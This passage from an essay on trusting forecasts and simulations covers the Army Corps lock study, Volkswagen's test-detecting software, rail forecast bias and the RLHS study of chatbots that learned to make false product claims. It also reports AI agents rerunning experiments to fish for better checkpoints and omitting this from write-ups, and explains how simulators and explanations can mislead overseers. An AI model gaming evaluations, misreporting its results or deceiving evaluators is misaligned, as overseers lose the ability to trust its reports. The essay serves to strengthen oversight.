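Sweeney took his evidence to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that handles disclosures by federal employees, and the Army's inspector general investigated. According to Associated Press' *Feds Find Army Corps Rigged Data* (2000), the inspector general concluded that Mudd had personally directed the change to a key statistic to show a positive net benefit, and that Fuhrman and Major General Phillip Anderson had helped create a climate in which the Corps abandoned objectivity. The inspector general's report also found "strong indications" of a bias towards construction throughout the agency. It cleared six other officials and alleged no crimes. All three officers denied wrongdoing.

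Mudd defended himself in a March 2001 statement, which appears in the U.S. Senate's *Army Corps of Engineers* (2002). He said he had rejected 1.5 because it was merely the midpoint of the experts' range, and that he had used the only grain data available. He also cited Manguno, who had testified that he couldn't rule out 1.2. The Army admonished Mudd by letter, but its vice chief of staff did not officially reprimand him because he accepted that Mudd had believed in his method.

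The defence is reasonable with respect to the value of *N*. The National Research Council found that nobody had checked any value of *N*, including Sweeney's 2.0, against the behaviour of real shippers. Loading points are often close together, so their circles overlap, which implies a value below 2.

According to the inspector general, Corps leaders also knew that the change was mathematically flawed. Sweeney objected that *N* is an exponent, so averaging three values of *N* doesn't average the three demand curves. He was right, but the error was probably small and would have slightly weakened the case for the locks. If the three bands supply 70%, 20% and 10% of the grain, the average *N* is 1.2. In the example above, averaging the curves correctly would then leave 62.0% of the traffic on the river, compared with 61.5% for the single value. The assumed values for the three bands and the decision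 to apply Iowa's average everywhere mattered much more.

The order of events is more damaging to Mudd. *Response to the Testimony of James V. Mudd* is partisan, since it comes from PEER, the campaign group that represented Sweeney, but it quotes the inspector general's account of Mudd's own testimony. At a meeting on 5 May 1999, Mudd joked that an *N* of 1.25 would justify large-scale construction, a guess based on model results he had seen since the previous autumn. He then told Anderson about a proposal for two or three more months of modelling and said, "I've killed that idea." Three weeks after the meeting, he ordered an *N* of 1.2.

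Mudd replied that he couldn't have known the outcome because the model did not yet include the environmental costs or the best timing. He couldn't have known the final figure, but he did know roughly what value the locks needed, and someone who sincerely thought 1.5 was poorly supported had every reason to want the extra work.

The National Research Council reviewed the study's methods rather than its motives and concluded that the Corps should not use the model's results at all. It praised the theory behind the model but found the data and many of the assumptions inadequate. It thought the 25% allowance for overruns was probably too low, but it called the approach to repair savings sensible, so a change that suits its sponsor may still be correct.

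### What happened to the locks

The Corps restructured the study and continued it. *Twice-Cooked Pork*, a critical report by American Rivers and others, describes how the Corps replaced its traffic forecast with five scenarios and recommended seven new locks in April 2004. A later review by the National Academies found that the Corps was still using two "different but arbitrary" values of *N*, with no data to support them.

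In 2006 John Paul Woodley, the Army's top civilian in charge of the Corps, called the cost-benefit analysis "uncertain". MPR News' *Locks and dams project moves ahead, hesitantly* reports that he still authorised the project, on the condition that new models could justify it. Congress authorised longer locks in 2007, even though Sweeney's disclosure had discredited the calculation. According to Iowa DOT, the state's transport department, the Corps was still updating its estimates of traffic and of shippers' sensitivity to price in the 2019 fiscal year. In 2022 the Corps allocated $732 million from a new infrastructure law to the first of the locks.

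Sweeney could expose the change because he had worked on the study and had the minutes, messages and earlier results. An outsider could have noticed that *N* had fallen since the Corps published preliminary findings in November 1998, but could not have known who ordered the change or that the economists objected. The law also helped, because the Office of Special Counsel can require an agency to investigate once it finds a substantial likelihood of wrongdoing (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, 2000). A lawyer from an environmental group that opposed the project helped Sweeney with his affidavit, which is a reason to read it critically, although the inspector general confirmed its main allegation.

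### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

Officials in the lock study altered the model, whereas Volkswagen altered how its cars behaved during an emissions test. American regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car's driven wheels turning on rollers while a driver followed a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesels detected these conditions from signals such as speed, running time and steering wheel position. It then switched on the full emissions controls, and at other times it made them less effective.

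The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that about 482,000 cars sold in the United States emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and can aggravate asthma. The agency later added cars with larger engines, which emitted up to nine times the limit and brought the total to about 590,000.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, the non-profit research group whose study uncovered this, expected American diesels to be clean because the limits were strict, and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable equipment. Their 2014 report, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, covered two Volkswagens that had passed the laboratory test. It found that on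 the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration can all raise emissions, so a gap between laboratory and road results doesn't prove cheating. The BMW performed well in similar conditions, which made that explanation less convincing. Volkswagen still blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator retested updated cars and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted using the software only after regulators made clear that they would not approve its diesels for the following year without an explanation.

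The engineers needed only cars that anyone could obtain, a way to measure them outside the laboratory, and the official result for comparison, so they could work without the company's internal documents or code. Their road measurements showed that something was wrong but not why, so regulators then needed the power to withhold approval.

Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem for tests of AI models, except that a model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone programming it to. An outsider would need records of the model's behavior in ordinary use to compare it with the test results, as was done with Volkswagen's cars, and usually only the developer has those records.

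### Passengers who never came

A single rigged study is little evidence of how common the problem is. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl looked for a wider pattern in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2005) by comparing forecast traffic with actual traffic for 210 transport projects (27 rail and 183 road) in 14 countries.

| | Rail | Road |
|---|---|---|
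| Average difference from forecast | 51% lower | 9.5% higher |
| Projects more than 20% off | 84% | 50% |
| Projects more than 40% off | 72% | 25% |

On average, rail forecasts were about double the actual number of passengers, and roughly nine in ten were too high. Road forecasts were also often badly wrong, but some were too high and others too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also found that forecasts had not become more accurate over 30 years, despite better data and more sophisticated models.

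The researchers exposed the pattern without inside access to any project, but they needed each project's original forecast and a later count, and at least one of these was often missing. This makes the sample less representative than its size suggests, because an organisation that keeps both figures may also forecast more carefully.

### Deception, optimism or selection?

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suspect that political incentives explain much of the difference between rail and road. Railways often have to compete for public money, so their promoters gain from forecasting heavy use. People involved in rail projects gave deliberate slanting as one of the most common explanations for inaccurate forecasts. This is suggestive, but people are not always reliable about the causes of their own or their rivals' mistakes.

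Honest optimism could produce the same errors. Planners who have spent years on a railway may sincerely expect full trains and overlook why passengers stayed away from the last one. The lack of improvement over 30 years is evidence against simple ignorance, but it isn't decisive, because forecasters who move on to other work before a line opens may never learn how wrong they were.

Forecasts can also look biased even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose that ten proposed lines would each carry 10,000 passengers a day. By chance, five are forecast to carry 5,000 and five 15,000, so the forecasts are right on average. If the government builds only lines with a forecast above 12,000, every line it builds will carry a third fewer passengers than forecast. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau show in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013) that selection alone can create a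 pattern that looks like deception.

Selection must account for some of the shortfall in any field that approves projects based partly on their forecasts, but it is less convincing as the whole explanation for rail. For selection alone to make the average forecast twice the real figure, honest errors would have to be very large, and approval would have to depend heavily on the forecast.

The lock study shows that honest and dishonest errors can occur in the same analysis. Independent consultants forecast that annual traffic at Locks 27, near St. Louis, would grow by 10.5 million tons between 1992 and 1999. It grew by about 1.9 million. Sweeney, who accused his superiors of manipulating almost everything else, said that nobody had put pressure on this forecast. The National Research Council attributed the error largely to extrapolating past trends and paying too little attention to farming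 in the rest of the world. Comparing forecasts with outcomes would have revealed the traffic error but not the change to *N*, because nobody can observe *N* by counting barges.

Separating the three explanations requires different evidence. Deception usually leaves behind earlier drafts, instructions, or private estimates that differ from the published ones. Deception is especially likely if someone knew which value would secure approval before choosing it, as Mudd seems to have done. Volkswagen's software was itself evidence of intent, because excessive optimism doesn't explain why engineers would write code to detect a test.

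If optimism is the cause, forecasters' private estimates should match their published ones, and showing them the results of similar past projects should make them more cautious. Forecasters with no stake in approval should be more accurate, but that would also be true if the cause were deception.

The best practical test for selection is to look at projects that governments approved for reasons unrelated to the forecast, such as a promise made before anyone had estimated the traffic. If their forecasts are as inflated as those for other projects, selection can't be the main cause. Checking rejected projects would be better, because unbiased forecasts for them should be too low on average, but a railway that was never built has no traffic to compare with its forecast.

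Flyvbjerg and colleagues had hundreds of forecasts and outcomes but few drafts, so they could measure the bias much better than they could explain it. Sweeney had the drafts for one study and could show who had changed what. An overseer who only wants a more accurate number can use past errors to correct a forecast without knowing what caused them, but one deciding whether to trust the same forecaster again needs to see the drafts.

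## Does it help to show evaluators simulated outcomes, and must the simulator be independent?

Unlike the Army officers and Volkswagen's engineers, who knew which result they wanted, an AI system can learn to produce flattering results without anyone intending it, if its training rewards it for pleasing the people who judge its advice. The strongest evidence that simulated outcomes can help comes from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which tried to remove that reward. It found that small shopping chatbots gave much better advice when evaluators saw a simulated outcome before rating the advice, a method called hindsight simulation. The simulator doesn't have to be a separate AI model, but the chatbot must not be able to change the simulated outcome by what it tells the customer.

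### Why on-the-spot ratings reward raised hopes

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Evaluators compare two conversations, and training makes the chatbot more likely to behave as it did in the one they preferred. Evaluators who judge as soon as a conversation ends have to guess how the advice will turn out, and the conversation influences their guess. A chatbot that tells a customer that a television has every feature on their list will get a good rating at that point, whether or not that is true, and training then makes such claims more common.

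Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways of valuing the advice. Foresight value is how well the customer expects things to go after talking to the chatbot. Hindsight value is how well they go on average in the simulator's account of the world. For a simple case with a few possible states of the world, the definitions are:

Foresight value = Σ *b*(*s* | *z*) × *EU*(*s*, *z*)

Hindsight value = Σ *P*(*s* | *w*) × *EU*(*s*, *z*)

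Here *s* is a possible state of the world, such as "this television plays 3D films", and *z* is the customer's state of mind after the conversation. *EU*(*s*, *z*) is how well the customer can expect to do if *s* is true, given what they will decide. The formulas differ only in the weights. In the first, *b*(*s* | *z*) is how likely the customer thinks each state is, which the chatbot can influence. In the second, *P*(*s* | *w*) is how likely each state is given *w*, the information the simulator has.

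### Buying a television

In one of the paper's examples, a customer needs a television that plays 3D films and would like the cheapest one. Option A costs $1,807 and option B costs $1,475, and both play 3D films. Option C costs $953, and its description doesn't mention 3D. The chatbot has all the product details, but the customer sees only the prices.

Liang and colleagues score the result as the customer's true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that lacks the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. The table assumes that C can't play 3D films.

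| Customer's decision | True utility |
|---|---|
| Buys B | 1,475 / 1,475 = 1 |
| Buys A | 1,475 / 1,807 = 0.82 |
| Buys nothing | 0 |
| Buys C | −1 |

The chatbot trained on on-the-spot ratings said that all three televisions could play 3D films and that C was the cheapest, so the customer bought C. If the customer was 95% sure that the chatbot was right, the foresight value was 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9, but the true utility was −1. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings said that C's description didn't mention 3D, and it recommended B, which has a utility of 1.

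The incentive to mislead is strongest when nothing in the shop is suitable. In another example, the customer wanted 8K resolution, which none of the televisions had. An honest answer leads to no purchase and a score of 0, but if the customer believes a false claim, its foresight value is close to 1. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback made the false claim, while the one trained on hindsight feedback said that none of the televisions had 8K.

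### What the training did

A language model produced the training data by playing a customer who visited two online shops, talked to the chatbot in each and decided what to buy. In the hindsight version, the simulator then revealed whether the purchase had the required feature. The simulated customer said which shop gave better service, and the team trained the chatbot on these preferences. Each task used 10,000 comparisons for training, and the team tested the results on 1,200 new cases.

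The table gives results for Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta. Liang and colleagues put the ratings on the same scale as utility, from −1 to 1.

| When the simulated customer judged the advice | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

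After on-the-spot training, the chatbot earned almost perfect ratings while leaving customers much worse off than if they had bought nothing. A second training method gave a similar result, with true utility of −0.51 after on-the-spot training and 0.18 after hindsight training. The same pattern appeared when chatbots recommended restaurants and online courses. Some of the benefit of hindsight training carried over to tests unrelated to shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, a newer model, Llama-3-8B, averaged 0.44 before training, 0.43 after on-the-spot training and 0.50 after hindsight training.

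### Two hundred shoppers

The team also tested the chatbots on 200 Americans from the online panel Prolific. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on hindsight feedback. After deciding what to buy, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

| | Chatbot trained on the spot | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
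|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (wanting to return the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

Before they saw the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally. Afterwards, they rated the misleading one more than a point lower, so showing the outcome helped people tell the two chatbots apart. None of the experiments with harm scenarios or campaign pictures measured this ability.

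Customers' on-the-spot ratings of the misleading chatbot barely correlated with true utility. The correlation was not significant (p = 0.47), which implies a value of only about 0.07 with 100 people in the group. Customers could judge the advice a little better with the hindsight-trained chatbot, which was more truthful. Its correlation was significant and probably about 0.34.

This is good evidence that seeing outcomes helps people judge advice. It is weaker evidence for simulated outcomes, because the shoppers learned a fact from the product list, and nobody has an equivalent list for an AI system before its release.

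### Independent of what?

Liang and colleagues' argument depends on one condition, that the chatbot's advice affects the simulated outcome only through what the customer buys. If the customer buys option C, the simulator must give the same outcome whether the chatbot praised C or warned against it. One way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot's own model can then act as the simulator, as it did in the last row of the training results, where true utility was still positive.

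If this condition holds, the simulator can make quite a lot of mistakes and still lead the evaluator to score the better option higher. Suppose it is wrong about 3D for one television in five, at random, and the evaluator gives +1 when the simulated television works and −1 when it doesn't. Option B works, so it scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, while option C doesn't and scores −0.6. The errors make the difference smaller, but nothing the chatbot says about C will change either score.

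Suppose the simulator reads the conversation and treats the chatbot's claims as true half the time. A false claim about C then scores an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 0.2, rather than −0.6. If nothing in the shop is suitable, the false claim scores higher than an honest answer that leads to no purchase, which scores 0. Training would therefore reward the lie, even though the evaluator sees a simulated outcome every time.

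OpenAI's simulation of GPT-6 Astra doesn't fully meet the independence condition, because its monitor relied partly on the model's own reasoning. A check based only on the model's actions, such as which files it deleted, would be harder for the model to influence.

Even when the simulator doesn't depend on what the chatbot says, the chatbot can still affect the simulated outcome through the customer's choice. If a simulator always credited one brand of television with 3D, even when the brand didn't have it, a chatbot could learn to recommend that brand without making a false statement. Consistent mistakes can therefore be exploited, while random ones are fairly harmless. The search for policies with the highest perceived mitigation may have similarly exploited a language model's bias toward certain kinds of stories. Liang and colleagues are right that the chatbot gains nothing by trying to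 distort the simulator's errors, but it can gain from existing ones.

### How far do the shopping results extend?

The raters in training were simulated by Llama-3.1-70B, a larger model, which played the customer, made the comparisons and, in the main results, also simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues compared its preferences with those of real people in ten shopping scenarios, each judged by 30 people, and it agreed with the human majority in all ten. With only ten scenarios, though, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be as low as 70%. A purchase also either has the required feature or doesn't, and raters may agree much less about whether a simulated benefits system treats people fairly.

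The chatbots had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which was small even when the study came out. The study doesn't show whether a more capable model would give better advice from the start or find ways to mislead that the simulator doesn't reveal.

One failure shows how a model might do this. In most of the study, customers learned only about the product they bought, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, priced at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said the $950 machine was the only suitable one, and the customer bought it. The simulated outcome would have been favourable because the racks were adjustable, and the customer would never have learned about the cheaper machine.

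Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, although the chatbot's statement was also false. They also tested "oracle hindsight", in which the customer learns the facts about every option, and found that ratings matched true utility more closely. This matters for overseers because a simulation of a proposed hospital chatbot might correctly predict few serious errors, yet not show that a simpler system, or an extra nurse on the phones, would have led to fewer.

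The shopping outcomes were also immediate and simple. Liang and colleagues say that processes with many stages will need simulations that adapt as events unfold. The simulator can make new errors at each additional stage.

### If approval rewards the simulator

In the shopping study, training rewarded the chatbot but never the simulator. The results therefore don't cover a simulator whose makers benefit when evaluators approve, or one that is rewarded in training for that approval.

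If training rewarded the simulator whenever the evaluator gave a high rating, the simulator could earn the best ratings by showing a working television every time. Option C would then score +1, just like option B, and false claims would again be rewarded. The evaluator would again be judging a prediction made to look attractive, but it would come from the simulator instead of the chatbot. This might even be worse than having no simulation, because an evaluator who thinks they have seen the outcome has less reason to doubt it.

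This could happen even if some of the simulated outcomes were bad. A simulator might learn to show small, easily fixed problems, which make its output look candid, while leaving out a problem serious enough to stop the release. An evaluator with only the simulator's output would struggle to tell this from an accurate result.

People can have the same effect without training anything, as the Army officers did by lowering a number in the lock study. Using a different company's AI model as the simulator wouldn't prevent this if the team that wanted approval still chose the settings.

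### The lowest of twenty runs

Even an unbiased simulator can mislead if someone chooses which run to report. Language models usually give different results each time, so two runs of the same simulation may differ considerably. Suppose the number of incidents in a deployment simulation is normally distributed across independent runs, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30. The lowest of 20 runs will then average about 100 − 1.87 × 30 = 44 incidents.

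The table shows how the lowest result changes with the number of runs. The last column is based on a hypothetical overseer who approves any system with fewer than 50 simulated incidents.

| Number of runs | Average of the lowest result | Chance that the lowest is below 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 5 | 65 | 22% |
| 20 | 44 | 62% |
| 100 | 25 | 99% |

If a team runs a simulation 20 times and reports only the best result, a system that would pass one run in twenty can pass more often than not. A result of 44 incidents would be a reasonable estimate if the team had run the simulation once, but the best of 20 runs would also be expected to show about 44 for a system that causes 100. The average of all 20 runs would be within about 13 incidents of the right answer 95% of the time, assuming the simulator is unbiased.

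AI systems have already chosen among runs in their own research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a method of training language models that matched a recent human method they hadn't seen. After accounting for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Fable's didn't improve performance.

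Both models reported better results than these. When they stopped making progress, they reran almost identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance. According to Owen and Bye, the models' working notes show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

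The write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on. Owen and Bye say the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader would have had trouble spotting the problem. They don't know how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it seemed to have learned in training, but it didn't cite a source for the idea.

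This was one research task, not a set of impact simulations, but a developer could easily ask the same kind of agent to run a simulation and summarise it, and the agent would then choose which runs to mention. Even a complete, working simulation would not show that the agent had studied the right thing. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports on agents that had six days to work on the research questions from two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both resulting papers.

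### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An experiment with people doing a real screening job suggests that it can backfire when overseers ask an AI system to explain its conclusions as a safeguard.

In Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), 228 people screened 48 entries to a 2024 health equity contest run by MIT Solve, which holds contests for projects with a social purpose. Seventy-two counted as experts because they were Solve's employees, sponsors or reviewers, and the other 156 came from the wider community. Screeners either had no AI help, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, or saw the recommendation with a written explanation. They are closer to overseers than most experimental participants are, although they were looking for promising projects rather than dangerous ones.

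Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they saw GPT-4's recommendations, with or without explanations. When GPT-4 recommended rejection, an explanation made screeners 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation if the criterion was a matter of judgement, but made no significant difference if it was factual. Experts were affected as much as other screeners.

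Following advice more often improves decisions only if the advice is good. Later versions of the study compared the screeners' decisions with those of four human experts. According to an August 2026 summary by Okoone, a technology consultancy, the recommendation alone brought screeners' decisions closer to the experts', but adding the explanation removed that gain. Screeners with explanations rejected more entries that the experts would have kept. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* also reports that the explanations made people especially likely to follow advice to reject.

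The study's versions differ somewhat. In Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, both kinds of AI help led to better decisions than no help, and adding an explanation didn't improve them further. It is therefore uncertain whether a recommendation with an explanation is better than no recommendation, but no account that measures quality found it better than the bare recommendation. "Better" here means closer to the opinion of four experts, who can also be wrong about which projects will succeed.

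Okoone says that screeners agreed with GPT-4's recommendation about 75% of the time when they could see it, with or without an explanation, compared with 54% when they couldn't. A manager who tracked only agreement would therefore have missed the increase in wrongful rejections among screeners who saw the explanation.

The independence condition helps to explain why the explanations were of so little use. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 produces its verdict and explanation by the same process of predicting text. It could have written an equally fluent case for the opposite verdict, so a good explanation is very weak evidence that the verdict is right. The same applies to a harm scenario that an AI system writes to accompany its own risk rating. An explanation can still direct the reader to a fact worth checking. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on factual grounds, screeners who clicked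 around more were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had an explanation. But screeners chose how much to click, so those who clicked more may have already doubted the verdict.

### Persuasion by sheer volume

AI systems can also argue for a conclusion in conversation, and by 2026 they were more persuasive than very skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 online survey participants. In the first, participants discussed a British policy question by text with an AI system or a person, and rated their agreement before and after on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the questions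 and had researched them in advance.

The advantage seems to come from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the team limited AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims AI made in each conversation from about 37 to 12. Because the limit changed both length and speed, we can't tell which mattered more.

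More claims made a conversation more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

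That last result is the most worrying for an overseer. A board that discusses a simulation with the AI system that produced it could feel well informed because it heard 37 claims, yet have little idea which were true. But Hackenburg and colleagues tested members of the public, who had about 14 minutes, no staff, no duty to check anything and no decision to defend afterwards. A board with a week and a technical adviser might do much better.

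When the team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would be reassuring for general political views, but less so for an approval, because a board may take only days to make a decision that remains in force for years.

### When a simulation changes the outcome

An argument about nuclear crises concerns a different kind of dependence, in which the simulation influences the real event. Suppose a government's AI system repeatedly generates vivid scenarios in which a rival responds to a naval exercise with a nuclear strike. The scenarios are meant only to help planners prepare, but after seeing enough of them, leaders may start to regard an unlikely event as a normal possibility. When the rival then moves some missiles for an unclear reason, the scenario seems to explain why. The government raises its alert level,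 the rival sees this as preparation for an attack, and both sides move closer to the war described in the scenarios.

If this happened, the simulation would look accurate, because the rival would have become more threatening. Comparing the simulation with events would then reward the system for helping to cause the crisis. OpenAI's forecasts of chatbot misbehaviour have much less of this problem, since a predicted rate in a technical paper doesn't change what users type.

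The argument is plausible, but it relies on past intelligence failures, research on human bias and fictional scenarios, not on an experiment that compared leaders who saw such simulations with leaders who didn't. AI might also calm a crisis by suggesting harmless explanations for the rival's behaviour. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment hosted an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan, in which participants slowed down to question the AI system's reasoning. Slowing down could prevent a rash decision, but it could also do harm if leaders have to act quickly.

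## What should an overseer require before a simulation counts as evidence?

An overseer has reason to treat a simulation as evidence if its result could have counted against the deployment and if someone has checked how often similar simulations were right. The seven requirements below help establish both, and a review can take them in order. Most of the support for them comes from epidemic forecasting, where researchers have compared the forecasts of dozens of models with what later happened.

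### Assumptions, and how much they matter

The developer should start by listing the assumptions behind the result, with a value for each, so that anyone can later check whether they held. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub did this when it asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same written scenarios. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two values of one uncertain factor (say, 70% or 80% of people vaccinated) with two values of another.

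*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) compared these assumptions with what happened. Data were available for 19 of the factors, and the real value fell within the assumed range for 14 of them. But in 7 of the 14 published rounds, a variant that the scenarios had left out became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Because the assumptions were written down, everyone could see when a projection no longer applied. An overseer can use a list of assumptions in the same way, by approving a deployment only while its use stays within the assumed range.

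The main drawback is delay. The hub took an average of five weeks to go from agreed scenarios to published projections, and Omicron made one round obsolete before its release. A list also can't include assumptions that nobody has noticed, such as those built into simulated people.

Sensitivity analysis shows which of the listed assumptions matter. In the hub's first round after the Omicron wave, some models gave very different projections depending on how immunity faded, even when its average duration and minimum level were held constant. That round's projections performed poorly, and an overseer who knew how sensitive the models were would have had a reason to distrust the projections beforehand.

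The overseer should choose at least some of the changes to test, because a developer can pick harmless ones, such as the IIASA energy team's doubling of every cost. Testing ten assumptions one at a time takes 11 runs, including the original. Testing every combination of two values for each takes 1,024 runs, so most reviews will miss some interactions between assumptions.

### Every run, and a naive baseline

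The overseer should also see every run, including abandoned ones, since the lowest harm estimate from twenty runs can make a dangerous system look safe. An automatic log is better than the developer's own list and takes very little effort to keep.

Choosing among models can mislead as badly as choosing among runs. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored 28 models that predicted weekly deaths in American states one to four weeks ahead. Every model gave the best forecast for some place and week, so even the worst model's backers could have selected an impressive set of successes. The forecast that combined all the models was the most accurate overall, yet it ranked first less often than any other.

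The naive baseline in that study predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's, with a range based on past weekly changes. Eighteen of the 28 models, including the combined forecast, had less error than the baseline. An earlier count of 23 models, which covered only 2020, found that about half did. These were mostly serious teams with good data, so an overseer shouldn't assume that a sophisticated simulation predicts better than repeating the latest figure.

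The study's score rewards narrow intervals and penalises misses, so lower is better. For a 95% interval, the score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance from the interval to the real number if that number falls outside it. If 100 people die, an interval of 80 to 120 deaths scores 40 and an interval of 95 to 105 scores 10. The narrower interval would score 210 if 110 people died. The full score combines several such intervals with the central estimate.

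| Forecast | Error relative to the naive baseline | Share of real figures inside the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models combined | 0.61 | 90% |
| Best single model | 0.63 | 93% |
| A later model from IHME | 0.79 | 59% |
| Naive baseline | 1.00 | 88% |
| Worst single model | 3.17 | 87% |

IHME, the institute behind the figure of 60,000 deaths, had by then produced a model that beat the baseline, but its intervals were still far too narrow. Only three other models had intervals that contained the real figure as often as the baseline's did. An overseer should therefore ask for a comparison of the intervals as well as the central estimates.

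A baseline takes almost no work to produce if past figures exist. It is hardest to beat when little has time to change. Only 11 models had less error than the baseline when forecasting one week ahead, compared with 19 at four weeks. A baseline may also be hard to beat for a new version of an existing AI product, as OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 suggest. An entirely new service may have no past rate, and the best substitute is probably the harm rate of whatever it would replace.

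### Fixing the forecast and scoring it later

A developer who states the forecast and the scoring method before release can't adjust either one to fit the outcome. Epidemic forecasters do this routinely. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* compared its forecasts with three naive baselines. Its sequel, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, found that most models beat a naive baseline, but most failed to predict changes in trend.

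Conditional projections are harder to score because a developer can blame any miss on a failed assumption. Howerton and colleagues dealt with this by dropping the weeks after an unexpected variant took over and keeping only the scenarios closest to what happened. The typical single model's 95% intervals still contained only about 40% of the real case counts, compared with 79% for the combined projection. Failed assumptions therefore can't explain most of the single models' overconfidence.

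The combined projection had 58% less error for deaths than a naive baseline. But it identified only 24% of the periods in which cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when officials most need a warning. And in 18 of 42 comparisons, projections with less realistic assumptions were more accurate than those with the most realistic ones.

Scoring a simulation costs little if someone is already counting the harm. Otherwise the developer has to build a way to detect it, which can be the most expensive part of a review.

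### What a blocked deployment can't show

When an overseer blocks a deployment, nobody learns whether it would have done harm. Suppose a simulation predicts harm from 20 of 100 deployments, the overseer blocks those 20, and 4 of the other 80 cause harm. The overseer's records would be the same whether 16 of the blocked deployments would have caused harm or only one. If 16 would have, the simulation caught 16 of the 20 harmful deployments. If only one would have, the harm rate was 5% in both groups, and the simulation did not distinguish harmful deployments from safe ones.

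Luo and colleagues add that the usual statistical methods for outcomes recorded only for some cases don't work, or don't apply, for policy simulations.

Staged release solves part of the problem. The overseer lets a small, closely watched group use the system and expands access if the harm stays below a set limit. This provides some evidence about deployments that a cautious overseer would otherwise have blocked. It works best for common harms that show up quickly. If no harm occurs in 30,000 independent conversations, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 10,000, based on the standard 95% upper bound of three divided by the number of conversations.

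A small trial can miss a harm that takes a year to develop, or one that arises only when millions of people rely on the same adviser. Attackers may also wait for the full release. Volunteers may be more skilled than later users, so it is better to select participants at random where that is fair to them. If the possible harm is irreversible, the overseer should usually not test the forecast, even if that means never learning whether it was right.

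### Past errors and a second simulation

Once a developer has a record of forecasts scored against real outcomes, the overseer can use it to correct the next forecast. If real rates in similar cases were typically 1.5 times the forecast, the overseer multiplies the new forecast by 1.5 and uses the spread of past ratios to set a range around the result. The earlier rescaling of GPT-4's predictions shows how much this can help.

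The correction takes little work, but it needs enough similar cases, and the choice of which cases count as similar is easy to manipulate. The overseer should therefore choose the comparison cases before seeing the forecast. Past accuracy is also an imperfect guide, because Cramer and colleagues found that different models did best in different phases of the pandemic. A developer who expects the overseer to multiply by 1.5 may submit a lower number, which is another reason for the overseer to require every run.

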